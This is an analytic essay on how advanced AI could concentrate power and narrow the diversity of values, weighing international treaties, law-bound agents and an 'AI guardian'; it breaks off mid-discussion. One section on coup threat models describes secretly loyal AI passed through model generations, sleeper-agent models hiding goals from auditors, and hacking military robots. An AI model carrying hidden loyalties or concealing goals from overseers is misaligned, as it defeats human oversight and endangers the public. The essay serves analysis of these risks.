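# International law or an AI guardian: protecting diverse values and limiting the power AI gives some people over others

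## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let a small group of people, firms or states gain lasting power over many others. Researchers call this AI-enabled power concentration, and it can happen without the technology malfunctioning. Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals intended by the people in charge of it. An AI aligned in this sense may still be terrible for everyone else, because the definition doesn't restrict what those goals can be. Some people worried about power concentration have proposed international law that would cap such power and keep different ways of life possible. Others would supplement or replace such law with an AI guardian, a single AI system with the authority and means to enforce limits on what humans do to one another.

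### An early statement of the question

Both ideas came up in a March 2023 thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. The thread began with the post *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, which supposes that developers have aligned an AI with its creator's wishes but not with humanity's. The post says that profit-seeking companies do much of the leading work and often act against the public interest when doing so is profitable. It argues that removing the profit motive would not help much, because people with early access to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most mental work) would use it to make themselves smarter and longer-lived. Their greater intelligence would get them more resources, especially computing power, which they would use to become smarter still. The best outcome the author could imagine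 was a benevolent dictatorship. The author thought a fight among several early users was more likely, and that such fights favour whoever will do anything to win.

Some commenters were less pessimistic. One expected most people to live in material abundance on something like a basic income, because providing it would cost whoever controlled the AI almost nothing. Another pointed to billionaires who give their money away and guessed that many people would use enormous power well. A third saw no technical gap between an AI that does what is good for one person and one that does what is good for people in general, and so thought the result would depend on the institutions around AGI projects.

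Göran Crafte proposed "some international laws that protect value plurality and possibly also a Guardian AI" in a comment collected on the forum under *All of Göran Crafte's Comments + Replies*. His short post *Value Pluralism and AI* adds that international law would require "every AI and every owner of an AI" to adopt a document explaining basic values, including survival, knowledge, beauty and love. The guardian would watch over the diversity of values in the world.

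An anonymous commenter called this "suicide for humans", imagining a machine with military capabilities that could improve itself and do anything it wanted, that humans could not edit, and whose makers had merely tried to make it good. Another reader took Crafte to be proposing only "some limits on the power humans can exert on one another", and thought those limits would probably lie far beyond the limits that ignorance, technology and morality already set for nearly everyone. The reply was that wanting such limits amounts to wanting a perfectly reliable tool to use against other nations, and that everyone who wants one ends up in an arms race.

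These readers may not have been arguing about the same machine. Crafte never specified what a guardian could do, who could change it, or who would write the document. His only argument for trusting it was to ask why an AI charged with defending plurality would come to prefer paper clips (the stock example of a worthless goal that a powerful AI might pursue). He also wrote elsewhere on the forum that it seemed "pretty clear" to him that a superintelligence, "more or less artificial", already exists and keeps an eye on the planet. The exchange is an early and brief statement of the question and carries no authority on the answer. The plan is also awkward because it tries to protect a diversity of values by legally requiring every AI owner to adopt one document about them.

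### Domination

Even if the optimistic commenters are right, and the people who control the most powerful AI keep everyone else comfortable, something still seems wrong with the arrangement. The most influential account of what is wrong comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls it domination. On the definition that Gädeke (2019) takes from him in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, A dominates B to the extent that A can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the choices open to B. A therefore dominates B by having this power, even if A never uses it.

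Pettit and other republicans (members of a tradition in political thought, not the American party) hold that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and mostly leaves him alone, which is the standard example of their view. If freedom were just the absence of interference, the slave would be largely free, and freer still once he learned to read the master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find this absurd. In their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains, the slave is unfree because law and custom let the master do as he pleases. A colony that its empire benignly neglects is unfree for the same reason. A population living well on an allowance from the owners of AI would also be unfree if the owners could stop the allowance whenever they liked.

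A promise of good behaviour does not change this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans hold that self-restraint by the powerful does not even reduce domination, and that only external checks can. They apply this to private parties as well as to the state, which matters here because a company or a government might hold the AI.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of check on power is enough. On a procedural view, power stops being arbitrary when effective, commonly known rules reliably constrain it. On a democratic view, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. The philosopher Frank Lovett imagined a dominant group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. On the procedural view, which Lovett was defending, this reduces domination even though the rules still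 favour the group. A treaty that the leading AI powers drafted to suit themselves might likewise pass the procedural test but fail the democratic one.

The definition also has trouble because the capacity to interfere is so common. Any strong person could overpower a weaker one, and any crowd could gang up on anybody. Some republicans answer that a capacity counts only if its holder could use it without facing a penalty, and that a crowd counts only if its members are already poised to act together. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, doubts that such repairs will work. He argues that citizens need the power to resist their government if it is not to dominate them, but that citizens with that much power can also dominate any individual. Much the same could be said of a coalition of states strong enough to restrain the owners of powerful AI. Simpson's argument counts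 against any promise to abolish domination, but domination comes in degrees, so the argument leaves open whether law can reduce it.

### Value diversity, value pluralism and relativism

Crafte wanted law to protect "value plurality", a phrase that covers several different ideas.

People and communities live by different values. Some communities hold that killing animals for food is wrong, and others consider it acceptable. Different customs do not always reflect different values, because two societies may act on the same value differently when their conditions differ. But *Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998) gives the relativist's reply that this cannot explain every dispute, with eating animals as one example.

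According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, pluralists hold that there are several basic values and that none of them reduces to the others or to a single "supervalue". For example, a judge torn between mercy and justice may find no common unit in which to weigh them. Value pluralism does not settle whether values are objective, so a pluralist can believe that mercy and justice both really matter for everyone.

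Relativism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes its main philosophical form as the view that the truth or justification of a moral judgment is relative to some group of persons. "Slavery is wrong" could then be true by one society's standards and false by those of another that keeps slaves. Isaiah Berlin, perhaps the best-known pluralist, rejected this view. In a passage reprinted in *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he refused to treat the choice between kindness and concentration camps as a matter of taste, like whether to take milk in coffee. He thought that human values were many but finite. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, likewise says that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value.

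The difference matters in practice for a protective regime, because neither the fact of diversity nor either of the two theories creates a duty to protect other people's ways of life. A relativist would find it especially hard to defend a universal duty of tolerance, because relativism implies that such a duty holds only for some groups. The duty needs a political argument, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common version supports tolerating only reasonable value systems. A regime based on that argument could protect many ways of life without protecting slavery. Crafte's post doesn't address these distinctions. It moves from the many things that any one person desires to a machine that watches over the values of the whole world.

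States could probably agree on rules without agreeing on any of this philosophy. Google DeepMind (2020) discussed overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept, as a way to align AI without imposing one group's values. It singled out human rights as promising, though not wholly uncontested. AI researchers also use "pluralistic" in their own sense. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the word for systems that can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives. One firm could own such a system outright, so variety in the system's answers would not protect people from domination by that firm.

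### How a treaty comes to bind

Crafte addressed his law to AIs and their owners, but international law mostly works through states. Its main instrument is the treaty, which the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. For example, governments could negotiate a treaty forbidding any state or company to use AI to watch an entire population.

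Adopting the treaty's text does not bind any state to the ban. Signing it does so only if the treaty gives signature that effect or the states agree that it should. However, a state that signs subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification is the act by which a state consents internationally to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. The ban then binds the state once the treaty enters into force, which happens on the terms the treaty sets, such as a minimum number of ratifications. If the treaty sets no terms, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. This can take a long time. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) has still not entered into force.

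A state may try to join with a reservation, a statement that it will not be bound by some provision, or only by a modified version of it. For example, a government might ratify the surveillance ban but exempt its intelligence services. The drafters can prohibit all reservations. If they don't, the United Nations convention rules out those incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. An exemption for intelligence services very likely is incompatible, but much depends on whether other parties object. By default, a state that doesn't object within twelve months counts as having accepted the reservation. A valid reservation also reduces the other party's obligations to the reserving state to the same extent.

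Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A party can withdraw if the treaty allows it or all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party normally has no right to withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In those cases, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. A fundamental change of circumstances can also release a party, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it both removed an essential basis of their consent and radically transformed their remaining obligations. Governments that wrote into the treaty that they expected rapid AI progress would find it harder to leave on this ground.

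If a serious violation of a treaty by one party would radically change every party's position, any other party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself. This would plausibly apply to a cap on AI capabilities, since a state that kept to the cap while a rival broke it could fall behind permanently. But the United Nations convention does not let parties use this ground to suspend provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. If the treaty counted as humanitarian, a clause shielding people from AI-run persecution might therefore remain in force even after a violation led parties to suspend a limit on computing power.

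States that stay out of the treaty have no obligations under it unless they accept one in writing. The same rule may still bind them through custom, which is general practice that states follow because they regard it as law. For example, the United States had not ratified the Vienna Convention by February 2026, though 118 states had, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. But LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the convention as a codification of binding custom, and to the extent that this is right, its rules also bind the United States. Custom usually takes years of consistent practice to form, so it is a doubtful tool for a technology that changes every few months. Soft law, which consists of declarations, recommendations and voluntary pledges, is quicker but creates no binding duty. States sometimes turn its content into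 treaties later, as they did with much of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

A company cannot ratify the surveillance ban, and in most cases the ban does not bind it directly. The state promises to control the company and keeps that promise through domestic statutes, licences, inspections and penalties. Some constitutions let courts apply a ratified treaty as it stands, while others require parliament to pass a law first. If parliament never passes one, the state is in breach, but the company may have done nothing illegal. The main exception to this reliance on domestic law is international criminal law, which holds individuals directly responsible for crimes such as genocide. The reliance is a serious weakness when the danger comes from a government, because the government is then responsible for enforcing a limit on itself.

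### Three candidate protections

Treaties, the most familiar of the candidates, regulate AI through governments. They leave AI systems as obedient as before, so they work only if states comply and police their own firms and officials.

Another approach builds the limit into the AI. Treaty-following AI agents would obey their principals (the people or bodies they act for) unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. *Learning Societal Values from Law as Part of an AGI* makes the related suggestion that public law could give an AI a reliable picture of the values a society has legitimately endorsed. An official who wanted to spy on a whole population would then need an AI that would carry out the surveillance, as well as a compliant legislature.

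The remaining candidate is the guardian, which would enforce limits on everyone directly, without waiting for any government to act. The candidates can be combined. A treaty could require states to deploy only law-bound agents and also create a guardian and define its powers. The guardian that the anonymous commenter feared, armed and impossible for anyone to edit, would have no such limits. By Pettit's definition, it would dominate every person on Earth even if it never harmed anyone.

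## How AI gives some people power over others

Rulers have always needed other people's help. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election must find soldiers to close the parliament, officials to run the ministries and workers who ignore calls for a general strike. Any of these people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, says that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

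AI labour could gradually remove this check. Much official work consists of reading, writing and deciding, which AI could do without robots. A president who replaced prosecutors and tax inspectors with AI would no longer have to worry about them resigning or talking to a newspaper. If robots and drones became good enough, the president could replace soldiers too, and would not need to replace all of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Once AI also did most of the ordinary work in the economy, a general strike would stop very little. The president could then discard even the allies who had helped with the coup.

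AI systems can also refuse orders. According to *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much language models help users who want to shift power, the AI company Anthropic already prohibits using its models to concentrate power illegitimately. But whoever trains an AI decides what it will refuse. A million copies of one system will probably all obey or all refuse, so getting them to obey is much easier than winning over an army of a million people.

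### What counts as extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that only got very rich from AI would not meet this definition, nor would a junta that seized power with drones and fell five years later.

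Stead and Hobbs hold that power causes harm only when someone uses it against others, while Pettit would object even to unused power. This disagreement affects when a protective regime should step in. If it waits for harm, the people responsible may already be too entrenched to remove, but if it acts on capacity alone, it will have to act against most of today's large states and some companies.

As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts that extreme outcome must explain why the available means of correction would fail.

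### How a small group could stage a coup

Forethought's account rests on three risk factors, all of which assume AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025.

The most direct way AI could give some people power over others is through an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A head of state, a general or a chief executive would then have power over everyone who used to be able to refuse them. This could happen without a plot. If a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, the robots may carry out illegal orders. It's also unclear what they should do in a constitutional crisis, when the courts and the president disagree about what is legal. According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping it within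 the law. Full automation would remove those operators.

A secret loyalty would instead give power to someone outside the chain of command, most likely the head of an AI company. The executive would replace the company's researchers with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until the army bought weapons that contained it. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought concedes that such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that detection methods will also improve. But it worries that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or won't get to see the training data.

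The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to decisive capabilities, which would give a few executives or officials power over everyone else. They could hack a military's robots, which may share the same flaws if one company's AI designed most of them. They could also have AI design new weapons and build them in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm. Neither plan requires making the state's own AI disloyal, and the second would work even if the army had no robots.

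Some people already have access to more advanced hacking tools than others. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had split Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity partners, into two tiers, with a more powerful model in the higher one. On 5 November the company announced a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for security research. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI rates its cyber capabilities "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework, and released it only to selected customers it had vetted. The company says the model helped its researchers write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that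 588 of them were previously unknown. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautions that independent verification is limited.

OpenAI has an obvious reason to keep such a model away from criminals, but restricting access also lets it decide who can use its best tool to find vulnerabilities in everybody's software. This is still far from the exclusive access that Forethought fears. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Google and Anthropic are also competing for the same customers.

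### Slower routes

Hadshar argued in an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, that power could also become concentrated without a coup. Nearly everyone now has labour to sell, which gives them some leverage over employers and governments. If AI did all valuable work, its owners would gain power over everyone who depended on them for an income. Governments could raise their revenue from AI companies and, like some oil-rich autocracies today, would have less reason to care about ordinary taxpayers. Rich people could also turn wealth into power more quickly. A billionaire today struggles to hire and coordinate a million suitable people, but could copy a million AI workers for the price of the computing power.

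Hadshar imagined an America that still holds elections. Party insiders pick the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies, and the candidates compete to offer the best state handouts. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment among themselves. She was clear that this is a prediction about future systems, and said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

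Surveillance gives governments power over their citizens. Before AI, states that spied on people needed staff to listen to the calls and read the files. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Cheap AI labour would also make it easier to punish opponents. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, but a leader with enough AI could investigate every opponent for every minor offence while leaving supporters alone.

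Of the ways AI can give some people power over others, persuasion has the best experimental evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI without knowing which, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

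The models seem to have won by saying more. Their messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, they made only about 12 claims and tied with debaters who had trained against the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Earlier research reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also suggests that factual detail is important for persuasion, though studies disagree about how much it helps to tailor a message to its reader.

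In the remaining experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger about 15 minutes of their attention, which few voters would do. The study makes it plausible that AI could swing a close vote if a campaign used it shortly beforehand. It doesn't show that anyone could use AI to control what a population believes,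 although nobody knows what hundreds of conversations per person would do.

If only some campaigns, companies or governments can use the most persuasive models, they gain power over the public. Giving everyone access may shift that power to the suppliers, because they decide which positions people can use their models to promote. Cheap persuasive models could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

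The last of the slower routes is the loss of public understanding, which would give power to whoever controls the AI that people use to follow events. Hadshar expects the world to change so fast that journalists and judges will need AI to pick out what deserves attention. A biased filter could then hide a secret deal or make a permanent shift in power look like ordinary corruption. Qureshi objected that people would distrust AI output about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people have learned to believe much of what they read online, but she granted that they might stop using AI if it became bad enough. She worried more about bias too mild to make them stop.

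### One state over others

Governments can also gain power over people in other countries by controlling the companies that supply them with AI. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

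In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. The more powerful Mythos 5 went first to government-approved American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

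The suspension is weak evidence that the US government wants to dominate foreigners, since it lasted less than three weeks and affected Americans too, but it is better evidence that the government can. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* explains that the United States had for years restricted exports of the chips and tools behind AI, but not foreign access to the AI itself. A foreign bank that relied on Fable 5 lost it that evening and had no say. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the order's legal basis is disputed. Unless a court or legislature rules such orders out, the government could issue another one, and on Pettit's definition that power is enough for domination.

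Some states are trying to escape this position. Mother Jones' *Trump blocks foreigners from using Anthropic's latest AI tech* (2026) mentions China and the United Arab Emirates, which are building their own "sovereign AI" infrastructure. Most countries will find that difficult. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes a warning that this concentration leaves the global south especially vulnerable. A state far enough ahead might also use AI to neutralise its rivals' military deterrents, in which case a coup in that country could decide who rules the others.

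### Reasons for doubt

Rival AI projects may keep one another in check. If several companies have equally good AI, one company's systems can help expose another's secret loyalties or defend against its hacking. Forethought accepts that a coup would be much harder if everyone had similar capabilities. But it expects the number of leading projects to shrink because training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could help the leader pull away, and governments may merge projects for security. There was still real competition in late 2026. However, competition between companies does little to limit the power of the government they answer to, and in June 2026 the US government restrained Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks of each other.

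Suppliers can sometimes resist a government. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist. A company's refusal looks a bit like the old check of soldiers refusing orders, but it is more fragile because the government needs only one capable supplier to agree.

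Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make exclusive access harder to maintain. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers complain that attackers already use such models with the safeguards removed, while Daybreak limits what defenders can do. So open models spread power, including to criminals. But they would do less to limit the power of a president with a loyal army, and running millions of copies still requires an enormous number of chips.

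Physical bottlenecks are probably the best reason to expect the most dramatic scenarios to take a while. Factories take time to build, and robots cannot yet replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1. But it concedes that robots need significant technical progress before they match humans at every task. These delays do little to limit surveillance or persuasion, which need no robots, and a chip shortage gives more leverage to whoever controls the supply.

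Some people reasonably think that power would end up less concentrated if a democracy led in AI than if a one-party state did, because elections, courts and a tradition of individual rights constrain a democracy's leaders. But the elections and courts depend on officials and soldiers whom AI might replace, and they mainly protect the country's own citizens. For example, someone in Kenya who lost access to Fable 5 could not vote against the administration that ordered the cutoff.

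### The routes to guard against

The routes overlap, but a protection that blocks one may leave others open.

1. Loyal workforces: a leader replaces soldiers, officials or staff with AI that obeys only that leader, and gains power over citizens and the institutions meant to restrain the leader.
2. Secret loyalties: an AI company's head, or someone else who can tamper with its systems, gains hidden control over the governments and armies that use them.
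3. Exclusive access: a few executives or officials use hacking, weapons design or strategic advice that nobody else can match to overpower everyone else.
4. Economic dependence: the owners of AI, and governments funded by it, gain power over people whose labour no longer gives them leverage.
5. Surveillance: a government uses cheap AI labour to watch its citizens and punish its opponents selectively.
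6. Persuasion: campaigns, companies or states with the best models, or the firms that supply those models, gain influence over voters and consumers.
7. Loss of public understanding: whoever controls the AI that filters information can keep the public from noticing or resisting a shift in power.
8. Power between states: a state that controls leading models, chips or AI weapons can cut off, pressure or defeat states that lack them.

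## How AI could narrow the diversity of values, and what protecting it means

AI could reduce the diversity of values through drift, in which millions of people rely on a few similar models to write, learn and make decisions, and gradually come to value the same things without anyone planning it. It could also do so through imposition, if someone with enough power made everyone else live by their values. Most of the research is on drift, and it mainly measures what models and people write, which is only loosely connected to what people care about.

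### Drift

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give varied answers to requests that have no single right answer. They took 100 such requests from real conversations and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They then used software to estimate how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

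Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed many of these answers and found the case weaker than it looked. Two answers to the same request score as similar partly because they share a topic, vocabulary and format. Even answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. But neither team compared the models with people, many of whom might well choose time as a river too, since it is an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from online workers but didn't use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

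Some of the sameness is a default that users or suppliers can change. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

Drift could also have a direction if models consistently amplify some values and suppress others, a risk that *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) calls "value homogenization". In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) looked for something similar in people's writing. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw GPT-4o's suggestions for the next few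 words as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple program guessed the writer's country correctly for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions often described worship and religious context, while those with suggestions tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

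Western-leaning software changed how Indians wrote within a single sitting, but the experiment did not test whether Diwali came to mean less to them. The researchers surveyed participants' values only once, to check that the two groups differed. The model always suggested Christmas as the first festival, but only 5 of the 36 Indians who received suggestions wrote about it, compared with 3 of the 24 who did not.

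People may keep their own ideas while letting AI choose the wording. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning contests. After ChatGPT's release, the programs grew more alike in details such as variable names, but contestants' methods did not clearly converge. Burtch attributes this to contestants telling the AI which method they wanted and leaving the details to it. Contests also reward people for standing out, which ordinary life often doesn't. If Burtch is right, the danger for values depends on what people delegate. Someone who asks an AI to polish a eulogy still decides what to say about the dead, but someone who asks it whether to move a parent into a nursing home may be delegating part of the decision itself.

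*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring values. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Before advising on one of the dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. Although the models had been told not to recommend anything or promote any values, the people who chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal interests, especially achievement and power, than the readers did, on a six-point questionnaire. By the next task the difference had almost vanished. Participants had shifted in the same direction, but their value priorities had not become detectably more alike.

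Nobody knows what ten years of such conversations would do. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for studies that follow users over time, because short ones can miss lasting changes. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe one way in which small effects could build up. An AI learns its users' opinions and repeats them back. The users take this as independent support, become more confident and pass that confidence on to the AI's next version. In their mathematical model, one AI advises N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own opinion. The loop amplifies itself when

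(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to make the group increasingly confident in a false answer, even though its members keep collecting good evidence of their own.

But the people in this model never talk to one another, and the AI learns only from them. They are also estimating a quantity with a true value, and moral questions may not have one. Qiu and colleagues did find lasting drops in the variety of concepts in real users' messages after new GPT versions came out. But they found increases in some cases, and a new version may also change who uses the system and for what.

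The evidence suggests some drift in how people express themselves. Lasting drift in their values is plausible but unproven. This favours mild remedies, such as keeping several independent models available and letting people change a model's defaults. A government that policed its citizens' conversations for foreign values would probably do more harm than the drift.

### Imposition and lock-in

A ruler can impose values without changing anyone's mind, for example by closing the temples and using cheap AI surveillance to find the people who still pray at home. A ruler can also dictate what AI may write. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, quotes a 2023 rule from China's internet regulator that AI-generated content "should embody core socialist values". Companies can impose values less openly. Gardels also quotes Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, who complained that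 American models are "shaping our cultural understanding of the world". Mensch sells a competing product, but he has a point about dependence. Drift towards a single model makes imposition easier, because if most of a country asks one model for advice, its owner can change the advice for everybody overnight.

Rulers have imposed their values for thousands of years, but rulers die, their officials lose faith and their subjects revolt. The new fear is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes very hard to change or displace. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions. A broad one counts any property of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. A narrower one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top) whose values never change. The broader definition is better suited to a regime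 meant to protect diverse values, because several allied governments could entrench their values without forming a singleton. *AGI and lock-in* argues that AGI could make it feasible to entrench values for millions of years.

Lock-in would be bad even if the values looked good at the time. If the governments of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal, and people today probably have blind spots of their own. A regime that preserved every present culture exactly as it is would also be a kind of lock-in, and bad for the same reason. Cultures need room to change, merge and sometimes die out because their members prefer something else. A regime also shouldn't aim for as many values as possible, since the world is better without slaveholders even though their absence makes its values less diverse.

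### Whose diversity?

One forum discussion began with the suggestion that AI should protect every culture from every other culture. Someone replied that this makes sense for cultures that have their members' consent, but questioned whether it should cover Sparta or the Aztecs, and asked whether it is colonialism to want to stop human sacrifice.

The reply was that each individual is also a culture, and sometimes needs protection from the larger culture around it. The writer defined a culture as any process that preserves its own information, which includes bacteria. That definition is too broad to be useful, since taking antibiotics would count as attacking a culture. But treating individuals as cultures would protect the sacrificial victim, because it gives the individual a claim against the group. The writer also proposed looking for the smallest change that would let a culture live peacefully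 with others. For the Aztecs, this might mean ending the sacrifices and leaving their language, calendar and other festivals alone.

States are the easiest unit for a treaty to protect, because they sign it. A ban on attacking or coercing other states would help a small country whose neighbour had better AI weapons, but it would not help people threatened by their own government. Sparta's independence, for example, did nothing for the helots, the unfree population who farmed its land.

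Suppose the regime also protected minorities and peoples (communities with a claim to govern themselves, whether or not they have a state). Many helots belonged to a conquered people, the Messenians, so this would have given them a claim against Sparta. But the leaders of a protected group may also mistreat its dissenters, women or children, and the group's right against outside interference gives those leaders an excuse to keep outsiders from helping.

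Protecting individuals covers all of these people, but one person cannot keep a language alive. A government could let people speak it at home while closing every school and newspaper that used it. People therefore also need rights they can exercise together, such as the rights to run schools, meet for worship and hold land in common. The most defensible view seems to be that individuals come first, and that groups and states deserve protection for what they do for the people in them.

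This position is not neutral, because many traditions put God or the community above the individual. Their followers could still do so under such a regime, but they could not force unwilling people to join them. Anyone who thinks true faith requires such force would have a real complaint.

### The right to leave

An exit right is one way to protect individuals without telling communities how to live. It means a person is both allowed and practically able to leave their community.

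The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends an especially tolerant version in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as a group of islands, each with its own authority, where none has the right to reform the others. Members are free to leave, but the community doesn't have to make leaving easy. Kukathas accepts that some communities will treat their members badly. He thinks tyranny in scattered communities is less dangerous than a single authority powerful enough to correct them all.

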